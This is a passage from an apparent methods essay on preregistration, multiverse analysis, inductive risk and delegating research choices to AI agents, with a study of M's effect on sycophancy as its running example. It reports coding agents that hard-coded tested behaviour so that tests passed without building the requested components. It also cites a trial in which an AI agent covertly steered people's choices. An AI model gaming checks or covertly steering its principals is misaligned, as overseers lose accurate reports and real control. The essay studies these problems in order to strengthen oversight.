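Preregistration works best when researchers write the plan before the data exist. In a study that uses a language model to label texts, the data exist as soon as someone sends a prompt. A researcher can try 50 prompts in an afternoon, register the one that gives the result she wants, and present the next morning's run as the first. The registry's date stamp would be accurate and anyone who repeated the run would get the same result, so neither would reveal the earlier attempts.

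*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering a study before the release of the model it will use, so that the data don't yet exist when the procedure is fixed. The researcher develops her prompts on current models, then registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model comes out, she runs the procedure on it once and reports the result. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, so it might specify the developers, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. She also has to say in advance when she would reject a model for giving too many unusable answers.

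The team tested the proposal on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, which predate the public release of capable chatbots, were AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food logs and said which day had fewer calories, although neither the first nor the second day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on each model. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs. They then checked whether the same settings produced a hack on the next model released.

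Most hacks did not carry over to the next model. On the reviews, 17 of 23 failed, and on the food logs, 32 of 44 failed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 13 of the 100 reviews AI-written when it received them ten at a time, but the next model called none of them AI-written. The researchers also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

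The food-log result is weaker than it looks. A fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time, so if such results were pure luck, about 69% of them would disappear on a second try. The observed figure was 73%, so a fresh run on the same model might have removed many of these hacks too. Six of the seven hacks in the registered test came from this task. The reviews are better evidence, because every "AI-written" label there is an error that a particular model made. Even so, about a quarter of the hacks carried over, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

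The wait is short for now. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average. When the team planted real effects in the food logs, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run of the old model.

The method works when the model is a measuring tool, such as a judge. If the manager wants to know whether M makes one particular model less sycophantic, he can't find out by testing a different one, but he can register the judge's instructions and have the next eligible model do the judging. That would stop the agent from tuning the instructions until the judge's scores favoured M, although a flaw in the instructions that affects every judge would remain.

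### Locks and logged changes

Software can also stop an experiment from starting without its plan. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a test of ways to improve the checks on AI-written programs. The team wrote its hypotheses, exact statistical test and success criteria into a file before paying for any runs. The command that starts an experiment will not run if the file differs from the saved version by even one byte.

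Researchers can still run into problems that their plan didn't anticipate. In that study, one condition failed to run four times. Before the fifth attempt, the team wrote in a permanent log that it would record the condition as missing if it failed again. The fifth attempt also failed. The rule wasn't part of the original plan, but readers can see from the log when and why the team added it.

*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a stricter rule for changes. Anyone who proposes a change must declare whether they have already seen the results it affects. If they have, the researchers must report the results with and without the change. Suppose the agent finds on the second day that the judge misreads dates written in words. It should fix the judge, but if it has already seen M's score, it should report M's effect with both the old and the new judge.

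### Estimating every defensible version

Researchers can commit to a list of analyses, rather than just one, and report them all. In earlier work, this multiverse approach took a lot of labour. Gao and Xiao, whose experiment with 150 agents showed how much independent runs repeat one another, built a system in which agents do this work on published papers and no agent checks its own work.

The system first tries to reproduce the paper's main estimate, and stops if it can't. An agent then lists every choice it can find in the data and code, with the alternatives for each. A second agent grades each alternative as valid, questionable or invalid, selects a grid of combinations to run, and decides how to calculate statistical significance. All this happens before the system estimates any alternative. A third agent writes the program that runs the grid, and a fourth compares the program with the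 plan and can block the results until the program is fixed. Across ten papers from a management journal, the fourth agent found five errors serious enough to block the results. Further agents compare the decisive choices with what the paper says about them, and write the report.

There were 1,857 alternatives across the ten papers. The second agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final grids contained 1,755 specifications. For each paper, Gao and Xiao counted how many specifications had an effect in the published direction, and how many of those were also significant. The table shows six of the papers, which Gao and Xiao kept anonymous.

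| Paper | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How the outcome is defined |
| C | 95% | 3% | Whether the uncertainty reflects how units were assigned to treatment |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as comparisons |
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the model |
| H | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
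| J | 93% | 47% | An "effect" that appears before the treatment |

The results mostly kept their direction but often lost their statistical significance. The published papers said little or nothing about many of the decisive choices, and five of the ten explicitly gave an assurance that their own data did not support. One paper, for example, stated that a different way of calculating uncertainty left the results unchanged, but every main result lost its significance under that method.

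The percentages are easy to misread. Paper J looks fairly robust, but 90 of its 91 significant specifications also show an effect before the treatment began, which suggests that something other than the treatment produced the result. A study with little data will lose significance in many specifications even if its effect is real. Gao and Xiao did not draw the ten papers as one random sample, so the results don't show how common fragile findings are.

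Running the system takes a median of $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies a similar pipeline, from the same code repository, to 324 papers. It adds limits on what the agents can see. Agents that rebuild the data may not test the treatment's effect on any outcome, and no agent may read published criticism of the paper it is analysing.

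Fixing the grid in advance doesn't settle what belongs in it. Gao and Xiao had another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the exercise, and it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For Paper H, the first system chose a test based on the study's random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications was significant. The second system chose a different test, and 38% were. For Paper I, the second system did not include an adjustment for a trend that the first had included everywhere, and it found support in 46% of specifications, compared with 10% for the first. Each system made its choices before it saw the alternative estimates, so the results differed because the systems chose different methods, not because either had picked its test to get a particular answer.

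When a multiverse takes little effort to run, it also becomes easier to misuse. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a researcher could generate a multiverse and then pick the result she prefers. If the manager's agent runs 500 specifications of the sycophancy test, he should receive all 500 results, or a summary whose form he fixed beforehand.

### Finding the forks in finished work

Gao and Xiao ask one agent to think of the choices, whereas *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) extracts them from analyses that have already been run. It reads the code and report of each analysis, marks every decision in the code, and groups decisions that do the same thing. It treats two options as alternatives if one analyst could not sensibly use both in the same script, and people settle the doubtful cases.

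Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 analyses of the red-card data by Bertran and colleagues' AI agents, and to 19 of the original human analyses. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. Bertran and colleagues had sorted their agents' decisions using a fixed list of 21 kinds of choice, but 33% of the 1,120 items that Balaji and colleagues extracted fitted none of them. A plan based on that list would have left those choices to the agent.

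To find the forks that matter, Balaji and colleagues calculated each fork's effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analysts choosing each option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90/10 split gives about 1.2. They called a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and its effective number was above 1.5, and found 17. The choice of how to calculate standard errors had the most influence on whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported. Together, the 17 forks predicted only about 26% of the variation in verdicts and 3% of the variation in the estimated size of the bias, so fixing these choices in advance would have left much of the variation in results.

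The viewer that displays these decision points hides which way each option moves the result. Someone who uses it to write a plan can see that analysts disagree about standard errors, but can't use it to pick the method that gives the answer she wants.

### Reading an m-value

If someone hands the manager a single finished result, he can ask how unusual it is among the results that other reasonable analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues, who had shown that agents with opposite beliefs reach opposite conclusions, propose a number for this called the m-value. They have many agents with opposing and neutral beliefs analyse the same data, record every specification, and remove those that fail a review. If t₀ is the reported result and T the result of a randomly chosen specification from the remaining set, then

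m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

A p-value imagines drawing new data and repeating the same analysis. An m-value keeps the data and imagines drawing a new analysis.

For the immigration question, the set contained 4,392 specifications. One human team had reported that immigration reduces support for welfare, with an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero. The p-value is practically zero, but the m-value was 0.03, which means that about 1.5% of the agents' specifications, or roughly 65, gave a result at least that negative. Given the team's method, chance in the data can't explain the result, but few other analysts would have obtained one so strong.

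The middle 95% of the agents' results ran from 5.3 standard errors below zero to 2.9 above it. Two teams could therefore report significant effects in opposite directions without either having an m-value below 0.05. Of the 897 human results, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting.

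That interpretation depends on how well the agents' set represents what people might reasonably do. About 20% of the human results used model types the agents never tried. An expert who knew a better method that agents rarely use could get a small m-value for a correct result. Rebuilding the set with Codex changed little, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the results below 0.05. Since models can share defaults, this agreement shows only that the m-value doesn't depend much on which of these two agents builds the set. The set cost about $100, so a manager could afford one for any important claim about M.

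### What a locked plan leaves to the agent

Every plan omits something. A rule such as "Exclude unclear replies" leaves open whether a reply that gives two dates is unclear. Bertran and colleagues suggest giving the same specification to several agents and using the spread in their results to see how much it leaves open. If ten agents follow the manager's plan and find reductions of between 6 and 8 points, the plan fixes most of the choices that affect the result. If they find anything from no change to 12 points, he can compare their code, find the line where it differs, and add a sentence to the plan. He should do this on practice questions, because otherwise he would be revising the plan after seeing the results. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since ten copies of one model may fill the same gap in the same way.

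An agent may also ignore parts of the plan that nobody checks. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests on a demonstration page. In seven of those 12, it put some of the tested behaviour directly into the page, while the matching part of the library was missing or unused. All seven passed at least 221 tests. The instructions explicitly asked for reusable components, but the tests did not check for them.

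This was a programming task tested on only two models, but the same could easily happen with a research plan. If the manager's plan says "tune the baseline as carefully as M" and his software checks only the number of questions and seeds, the agent can pass every check even if it never tuned the baseline.

He could respond by prescribing every step of the work, but in the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a rigid workflow. When the agents organised their own work, they tested an idea using little computing time before committing much more to it. This finding applies to the search for methods, where an agent needs to react to what it sees, and doesn't justify letting the agent change the judge or the final test along the way. Chen and colleagues left the choice of the next method open but fixed how every method would be scored.

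The manager may also ask an agent to write the plan. Agents already do much of this work in the systems above. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote the method papers, and Gao and Xiao's agents decided which alternatives were valid and which significance test would count. A date stamp proves that the agent wrote the plan before it saw the results, but not that anyone else would have chosen the same plan. Suppose the agent's plan contains a judge that accepts polite evasion as a correction, and the manager approves the plan's 40 lines without noticing that one. The locked plan will then apply the agent's definition of sycophancy to every later run.

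## Value judgements inside methodological choices

If the manager approves a plan without noticing that its judge accepts polite evasion, he has also approved a view about which mistakes matter. A lenient judge will sometimes pass a model that misleads people, and a strict one will sometimes fail a model that is only being tactful. He can't settle which error is worse by collecting more data. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and the harm that follows from each error. Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the argument behind it is older.

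### Rudner's argument

In the early 1950s, many philosophers accepted that values influence which problems scientists study, but thought that the reasoning inside a study could be free of them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, disagreed ("qua" means "in the role of"). His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
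2. No evidence proves a hypothesis with certainty.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Scientists make value judgements as part of their job, because how much evidence a hypothesis needs depends on how serious it would be to accept it wrongly. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People rightly demand more evidence for the first. Choosing a significance threshold involves the same kind of judgement, because whether a 5% chance of a false positive is too high depends on its consequences.

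Rudner's argument applies even when scientists don't notice themselves making these judgements. A researcher may use a threshold of 0.05 because everyone else in her field does, but she still relies on a judgement of how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that leaving this judgement to habit or intuition put part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control."

### Reporting only the probability

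Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs a higher probability than a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for both, she may serve one of them badly, and the doctor's standard would be too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that she should give both the probability and let each decide.

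Rudner had answered this objection three years earlier. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so she still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more her job than accepting other hypotheses. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

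Jeffrey is right that people can have a degree of belief without accepting any statement about it. Someone who offers odds of 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating shows how confident she is by betting. But a scientist who publishes a probability has to decide when she has checked it enough. That decision matters little if every reader would act the same way on 0.85 as on 0.9.

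### When to treat a model as dangerous

To turn a probability into a decision, Jeffrey used a standard rule, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. Suppose the manager's company has to decide whether to release a model that may be dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, m the cost of releasing a dangerous model, and f the cost of holding back a safe one. If correct decisions cost nothing, releasing the model costs p × m on average and holding it back costs (1 − p) × f. The company should treat the model as dangerous when releasing it costs more, which is when

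p > f / (f + m).

If missing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for holding a model back is a probability of danger of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A company using the first threshold would hold back a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, and a company using the second would release it, even if they agreed on every fact about the model.

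Anyone who knows the cut-off can also use the formula to work out the ratio it implies, because a cut-off of c makes sense only if a miss is (1 − c) / c times as bad as a false alarm.

| Treat the model as dangerous above | Cost of missing a dangerous model, in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 0.11 |

### The same slides read three times

In Jeffrey's division of labour, values enter after the scientist has finished. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) found them at earlier stages of research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin for two years. Pathologists counted tumours on slides of the female rats' livers, and regulators relied heavily on the counts. A second pathologist read the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency,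 and seven more read them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The counts differed each time. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a consensus.

A pathologist in a dioxin study who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers, so dioxin will seem safer than it is and regulators may allow too much of it. Classing every borderline growth as malignant will protect the public better but may impose unnecessary costs on industry. When a slide is ambiguous, the pathologist has to decide which error she would rather risk.

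As a precaution, pathologists are usually not told which animals received which dose. Their errors then fall equally on all the groups, as long as the borderline slides are spread evenly among them. In this study, the two higher doses damaged the liver in ways the pathologists could recognise, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups, so the pathologists could foresee how their choices would affect the result.

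How scientists interpreted the counts mattered even more. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, and others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. With 50 rats per dose, the study could not detect an increase of one cancer in 100 animals, so it could not settle which assumption was right. Limits were about 100 times higher in countries that assumed a safe dose than in countries, such as the United States, that did not.

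In Douglas's account, values have an indirect role, helping scientists decide how much uncertainty to tolerate and in which direction. She agreed with Hempel that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to think it is.

A defender of Jeffrey can reply that a researcher who knows her method tends to give false positives can allow for this when she works out the probability, as Parker explains in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. But this correction requires known error rates, and nobody could measure them for the liver slides, because there was no better authority than the pathologists who disagreed about them. The manager can measure the judge's errors on factual sycophancy by having people grade a sample of replies, but for scheming he can measure them only on the cases he has planted.

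### Cut-offs and "incoherent" answers

A research agent can make the same kind of judgement by setting a single number in its code. In this invented example, a judge model scores each transcript of a safety test from 1 to 10 for deception, and a person investigates every transcript that scores 7 or more. The agent chose 7 and did not explain why in its report.

The manager has people read a sample of transcripts at every score. They find deception in 7% of those that scored 4, 12% of those that scored 5, 20% of those that scored 6 and 35% of those that scored 7. Ignoring the transcripts that scored 6 makes sense only if missing a deceptive one is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. Investigating those that scored 7 makes sense only if a miss is more than about twice as bad. So by choosing 7 as the cut-off, the agent treated a miss as between about two and four times as bad as a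 false alarm. If the manager thinks a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off should be 5.

Rules for excluding data also contain value judgements. Language models sometimes produce garbled replies, and the agent's code drops any that the judge rates as incoherent. Suppose it drops 20, and a person who later reads them finds that six contain signs of a deceptive plan. Dropping them avoided 14 pointless investigations but missed six useful ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a useful investigation is less than about 2.3 times as bad as running a pointless one. The rule can still be defensible, since a garbled reply may be weak evidence of what the model would do in normal use. But "excluded incoherent replies" sounds like routine cleaning, so a reader wouldn't know that the rule also involves a judgement about how bad it is to miss deception.

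Using the lenient ability check in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues implies that rejecting a harmless training method is worse than accepting a harmful one. A stricter rule, which passed a method only when the confidence interval for its score excluded any drop of more than 5 points, would imply the opposite. The lenient check suits a search in which later tests can remove bad methods, and the stricter rule would suit a final decision about release.

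### Judgements that nobody can list

In these examples, the manager can find the number and change it. Eric Winsberg, a philosopher of science, argues that nobody can do this in climate science. According to Parker, Winsberg's argument starts from how scientists estimate the probability of future warming, often from the spread of predictions across many computer models. Scientists built those models over decades, deciding which processes to include and how to simplify them. The evidence often did not settle these choices, and Winsberg argues that they then depended on views about which predictions mattered most or which errors were worse.

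Each choice also affected which later choices would work, and most climate scientists are experts in only one or two parts of a model. As a result, nobody could work out how every past choice should change the final probability. Winsberg says the values lie in the "nooks and crannies" of climate science and are too numerous and entangled to list.

Parker thinks that the influence of values on climate modelling has been exaggerated. Practical reasons often settle choices that the evidence leaves open. A team may add one process to its model before another because it already has the code, or because its members know that process best. Majszak (2025) adds that climate scientists handle some kinds of uncertainty with tacit knowledge and intuition rather than values. These are good objections to the claim that values explain most choices. But a choice made for convenience can still make one error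 more likely than another, and people who rely on the result bear the consequences.

A research agent that keeps building on its own changes creates a similar history in days. Its log makes that history much easier to reconstruct than a climate model's, but the agent also inherits code, default settings and benchmarks from people who may not have recorded their reasons.

### Whether careful wording avoids the problem

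Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid these value judgements by making their uncertainty explicit and wording their findings carefully. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as an example. Unlike Jeffrey, he does not require a probability. Scientists who cannot defend a precise figure can give a range or, failing that, an order of magnitude. They can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, leaving no serious risk of error to weigh.

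For M, this would mean replacing "M reduces sycophancy" with separate results for the lenient and strict judges. That is a better report, and the manager can apply his own view of polite evasion to it.

However, a carefully worded finding such as "somewhere between no change and a 12-point fall" is less useful than "a fall of 6 to 8 points", and someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for a lower risk of error. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, whatever form their advice takes. But Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, gives a new defence of Jeffrey's reply.

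*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a position between them, holding that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable when the choice of method adds little uncertainty to the uncertainty estimate and readers are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the report. The manager's case often fails the first condition, since changing the judge can reverse the result.

Hedging is also harder inside an experiment than in its final report. The agent has to decide whether to send a transcript to a person and whether to keep a change to M. It could carry probabilities through some of these steps, but eventually it has to act, and its cut-off will favour one error over the other.

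### When the ratio makes a difference

Rudner and Douglas show only that some technical choices carry value judgements. Douglas excludes cases with almost no chance of error and research whose mistakes would affect nothing outside the field, such as work on the properties of atom beams. Many choices in a test of M, such as using random seed 1 instead of seed 2, favour neither a false success nor a false failure. Adding test questions makes both errors less likely, so the main issue is whether the extra accuracy is worth the money.

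A choice that carries a value judgement may still have little effect if few cases are borderline. This is why rewording the judge's instructions in Zhang's study mattered for copyright requests but not for harassment. Similarly, a company that estimates two models' chances of being dangerous at 2% and 97% will make the same decisions whether its threshold is 10% or 50%.

The manager can therefore ask the agent to list the models it would flag at each threshold. If the two lists match, he doesn't need to choose between the thresholds. If a model appears on only one list, he has to decide how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one, which he can't learn by rerunning the test.

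## Whether research direction can be separated from implementation

A research agent that sets the cut-off for investigating a transcript also decides how bad it is to miss a deceptive one, although the manager meant to hand over only the work of running the test. AI companies describe a division of labour in which people set the direction of research and AI systems carry it out. That works only if a person can hand over the work without handing over the direction. The argument that people often can't has four premises:

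1. Setting the direction of research means settling which claim to test, what counts as an answer, and which question to ask next.
2. Some choices that look like implementation settle one of these things.
3. An instruction that leaves such a choice open leaves it to whoever does the work.
4. The person who gave the instruction doesn't, in practice, review the choice.

If all four are true, a person who delegates the execution of a study also delegates part of its direction.

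People who want humans to set the direction of research presumably want them to control more than the topic. A critic could argue that this definition of direction is too broad and that direction means only the choice of topic. The manager would then have set the direction when he asked about sycophancy, whatever the agent did afterwards. But he would have little control, because the agent's choice of metric could still determine whether he hears that M works, and so whether the company uses it.

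### Swapping the executor

To test whether a choice settles part of the direction, the manager can give the same instruction to a different executor and see whether the answer or the next question changes. If neither changes, the choice was only implementation. The table applies this test to four choices in a study of M, using invented results.

| Choice | What two executors do | Answer | Next question |
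|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Both train stably, one at twice the other's rate | Giving way falls by 8 points or by 7 | The same |
| Metric | One counts wrong answers under pressure, the other measures how far pressure lowers accuracy | No change, or a large improvement | Whether to drop M, or how to scale it up |
| Failed model | One drops a model that contradicts every user, the other keeps it | Giving way falls by 8 points or by 12 | Only the second asks why M sometimes produces such a model |
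| Null result | One accepts it, the other runs a larger test | M does nothing, or M helps | Whether to try another method, or how to improve M |

The learning rate is an implementation detail only within limits. If one executor sets it so high that training fails, he may report that M does nothing, and the company may abandon M. But he would probably admit the mistake when he saw the training log, whereas two people who chose different metrics could study each other's work and both stand by their choices. So when the answers differ, the manager should show each executor what the other did. If one of them withdraws his answer, better checking would have solved the problem. If neither does, someone with authority has to choose between the answers.

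Suppose the original model gives way on 30% of the questions, and five training runs of M produce models that give way on 20%, 22%, 22%, 24% and 0%. The last model contradicts everybody. One executor drops it and the other keeps it, but both report that M works, so a manager who compared only their answers would treat dropping it as routine cleaning. Yet one run in five went badly wrong, and only the executor who kept that model has a reason to find out why.

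The last case can go wrong because a null result from a small test leaves the question open. Kirgis and colleagues came close to performing the swap when they gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same task. Both reported a negative finding from tests that were too small, so a manager who had only swapped one for the other would have thought the choice made no difference.

The executors therefore have to differ in ways that matter, so ten copies of one model are a poor choice. The manager also needs several runs of each, because one executor can give different answers by chance. If one executor finds that M works in nine of ten runs and another in two of ten, the difference is probably due to the executors rather than chance.

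### Choices that make no difference

Most implementation choices would pass this test. Independent analysts who re-examined published social-science claims with methods they chose themselves usually reached the original conclusion. It would also be impractical for a manager to check every random seed and file format in a study.

This is a good reason not to review everything, but an executor makes many choices, and the argument requires only that some of them matter. If an instruction leaves 40 choices open, and each has an independent 2% chance of changing the conclusion, the chance that at least one does is about 55%. The manager has to find the few that matter, and can't identify them by how technical they sound.

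### What supervisors already leave to others

Supervisors have long left such choices to students and technicians, and science has still made progress. A professor might ask a student to find out whether a drug slows tumour growth, and the student picks the cells, the doses and the rule for discarding spoiled samples. The professor may learn of these choices only from a sentence in a draft.

The precedent of supervisors delegating research shows that people can tolerate handing over part of the direction, but not that supervisors kept all of it. The pathologists who classified the rats' liver tumours in the dioxin study were doing technical work, but regulators relied on their counts. Students are also a special case, because professors want them to learn to direct research themselves.

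In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't check every choice in a colleague's study may still have good evidence that the colleague is mostly trying to do good research. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. But an agent's log can record every command it ran, which is a more complete record than most students leave. A manager who reads the log could learn more about how the agent made its choices than a professor usually learns about a student's.

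### Stating what the result is for

The manager doesn't have to list every choice to control it. He can instead explain why he wants the answer. Suppose he writes, "Our medical reference tool gives up correct answers when users object, and we want to know whether M would stop that." A competent executor will then use medical questions, test objections to correct answers, and ignore praise for bad poems. The explanation determines the behaviour to test, the dataset and much of the judge's instructions.

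This is probably the easiest way to keep control of a study, but it doesn't cover everything. For example, the manager's sentence doesn't settle whether a model has given up the correct answer if it states the correct dose after three sentences agreeing with the user's worry. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies economic theories of delegation to AI systems that support managers' decisions, uses the idea of an incomplete contract for this problem. People can't specify every situation in advance, so the outcome depends on who has control when an unforeseen one comes up.

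The manager should leave out what he hopes to find, because a stated belief can pull an agent's results towards it. He can use the executor swap to check his wording. If several different agents read his purpose and write similar instructions for the judge, his wording has settled how the judge should be instructed. If their instructions differ, he needs to add a sentence that clarifies his purpose.

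### The right to decide and control over the decision

A manager can also review an agent's choices, veto them or redirect the agent. Whether this keeps the manager in control depends on what the manager knows at the time. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include boards of directors and managers, and thesis advisers and students.

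In their basic model, a principal (the manager) and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would do each party serious harm, so neither would choose blindly. The principal's best project is worth B to him. The agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well the agent's choice suits the principal. Each can make an effort to learn what all the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e.

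The principal has the last word. If he knows what the projects are worth, he picks the best one for himself. If he doesn't know but the agent does, he accepts the agent's proposal, because it is worth αB to him on average and his own guess could be much worse. His expected gain is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of his effort. The agent's preference decides the matter with probability (1 − E)·e, although the principal approves every project.

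Suppose the best option at each fork in the study of M is worth 100 to the manager, the option the agent prefers is worth 60 on average, and the agent understands the options 90% of the time. If the manager understands one fork in ten, the agent chooses by its own preference at 81% of them, and the manager gets 58.6 per fork on average, before counting his own effort. If he understood half of the forks, he would get 77.

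He also has less reason to study the options as he trusts the agent more. Raising E from 0 to 1 would gain him (1 − α·e)·B, which is 46 in this example. If the agent's favourite were worth 95 to him instead of 60, the gain would be only 14.5. A manager can sensibly pay less attention to a reliable agent, but this gives the agent more real authority. Aghion and Tirole add that the agent also gains real authority when the manager is overloaded or has to decide quickly.

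In their model, a boss who interferes less gets more initiative, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good projects. This benefit is probably smaller with an AI agent, which presumably works as hard either way. The subordinate in the model also gains something personal from his favourite project, such as a better career. The main result can hold for an AI agent that wants nothing, as long as the options it proposes are, on average, worse for the manager than the ones he would have picked if he had understood them.

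### Vetoes that come too late

Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who don't get involved until the thesis arrives. They usually have to accept it because they have no time left to investigate. A manager who first looks at a study in its final report is in the same position.

The manager can also let the agent proceed without approval and stop it if he dislikes what it does. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Reversing a project after it has started causes some loss, so the manager overrules the agent only when letting it continue would be worse. Small departures from what he wanted therefore remain. If the agent has run 150 experiments with a judge that the manager finds slightly too lenient, he will probably keep the judge, even though he would have changed it on the first day if he had known.

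AI agents can make some decisions much cheaper to reverse. If the agent saved every reply, the manager can have a new judge grade them all for little money. He can't repair the search as easily, because the old judge's scores determined which versions of M the agent kept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve each action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. By that rule, the manager should approve the judge before the search begins, and can leave the format of the final graph until the end.

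The same document recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. That suits actions whose failures people notice, but an agent would also build up a clean record if nobody examined its choice of metric.

The basic model may understate the problem, because its principal knows there is a decision to make, whereas a research agent can choose between two judges without mentioning that there were two. *Behavioural feasible set* similarly argues that an AI system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes ways for companies to disclose how many decisions they leave to AI, cites a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. Some would have chosen it anyway (half of them, if there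 were only two equally attractive options), so the agent's influence was smaller than 86% suggests, but it still appears to have been large.

Reviewers need the power to act as well as the information. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the work. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, reviews raised many of the right objections, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

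Review can still work. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal who doesn't understand the options can refuse to approve a proposal until the agent has shown, with evidence the principal can verify, that it isn't one of the harmful ones. The manager could do this by rejecting any report that doesn't list the agent's choices and link each one to the code. OpenAI's figures also suggest that people often step in during its agents' longer tasks, but the figures don't distinguish choosing metrics from restarting crashed jobs.

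### What human directions have added

If agents perform better when people guide them, companies have a practical reason to keep people involved. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues started nine agents from different, deliberately vague directions and let another nine choose their own. The directed team improved faster, ended with a higher score and kept its ideas more varied.

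More detailed guidance worked much worse. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but many that sounded principled did not work. Agents committed to these ideas wasted computing time that they would otherwise have moved elsewhere after an early bad result. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues suggest that, if only results matter, it is debatable whether a search needs good taste or only diversity.

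In August, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found no gain from starting agents with human-written ideas. The two studies conflict less than they seem, because the April directions were vague and the August ideas were complete designs. All the August agents also started with the same survey of published methods, so human ideas reached both groups. The April comparison used one team of nine for each condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

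Neither study let agents set the direction in the sense used here. In every run, people had already chosen the problem, the models and the scoring. The agents had to find a method that raised the score, and a person's suggestion of where to start looking made some difference in one study and none in the other. An experiment on direction would give human researchers and agents the same one-sentence instruction about sycophancy, have each group build its own benchmarks, and compare the methods that score best on each set.

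### How far researchers agree

The argument for keeping people in charge of direction also assumes that they are good at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Each proposal answered a motivating question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

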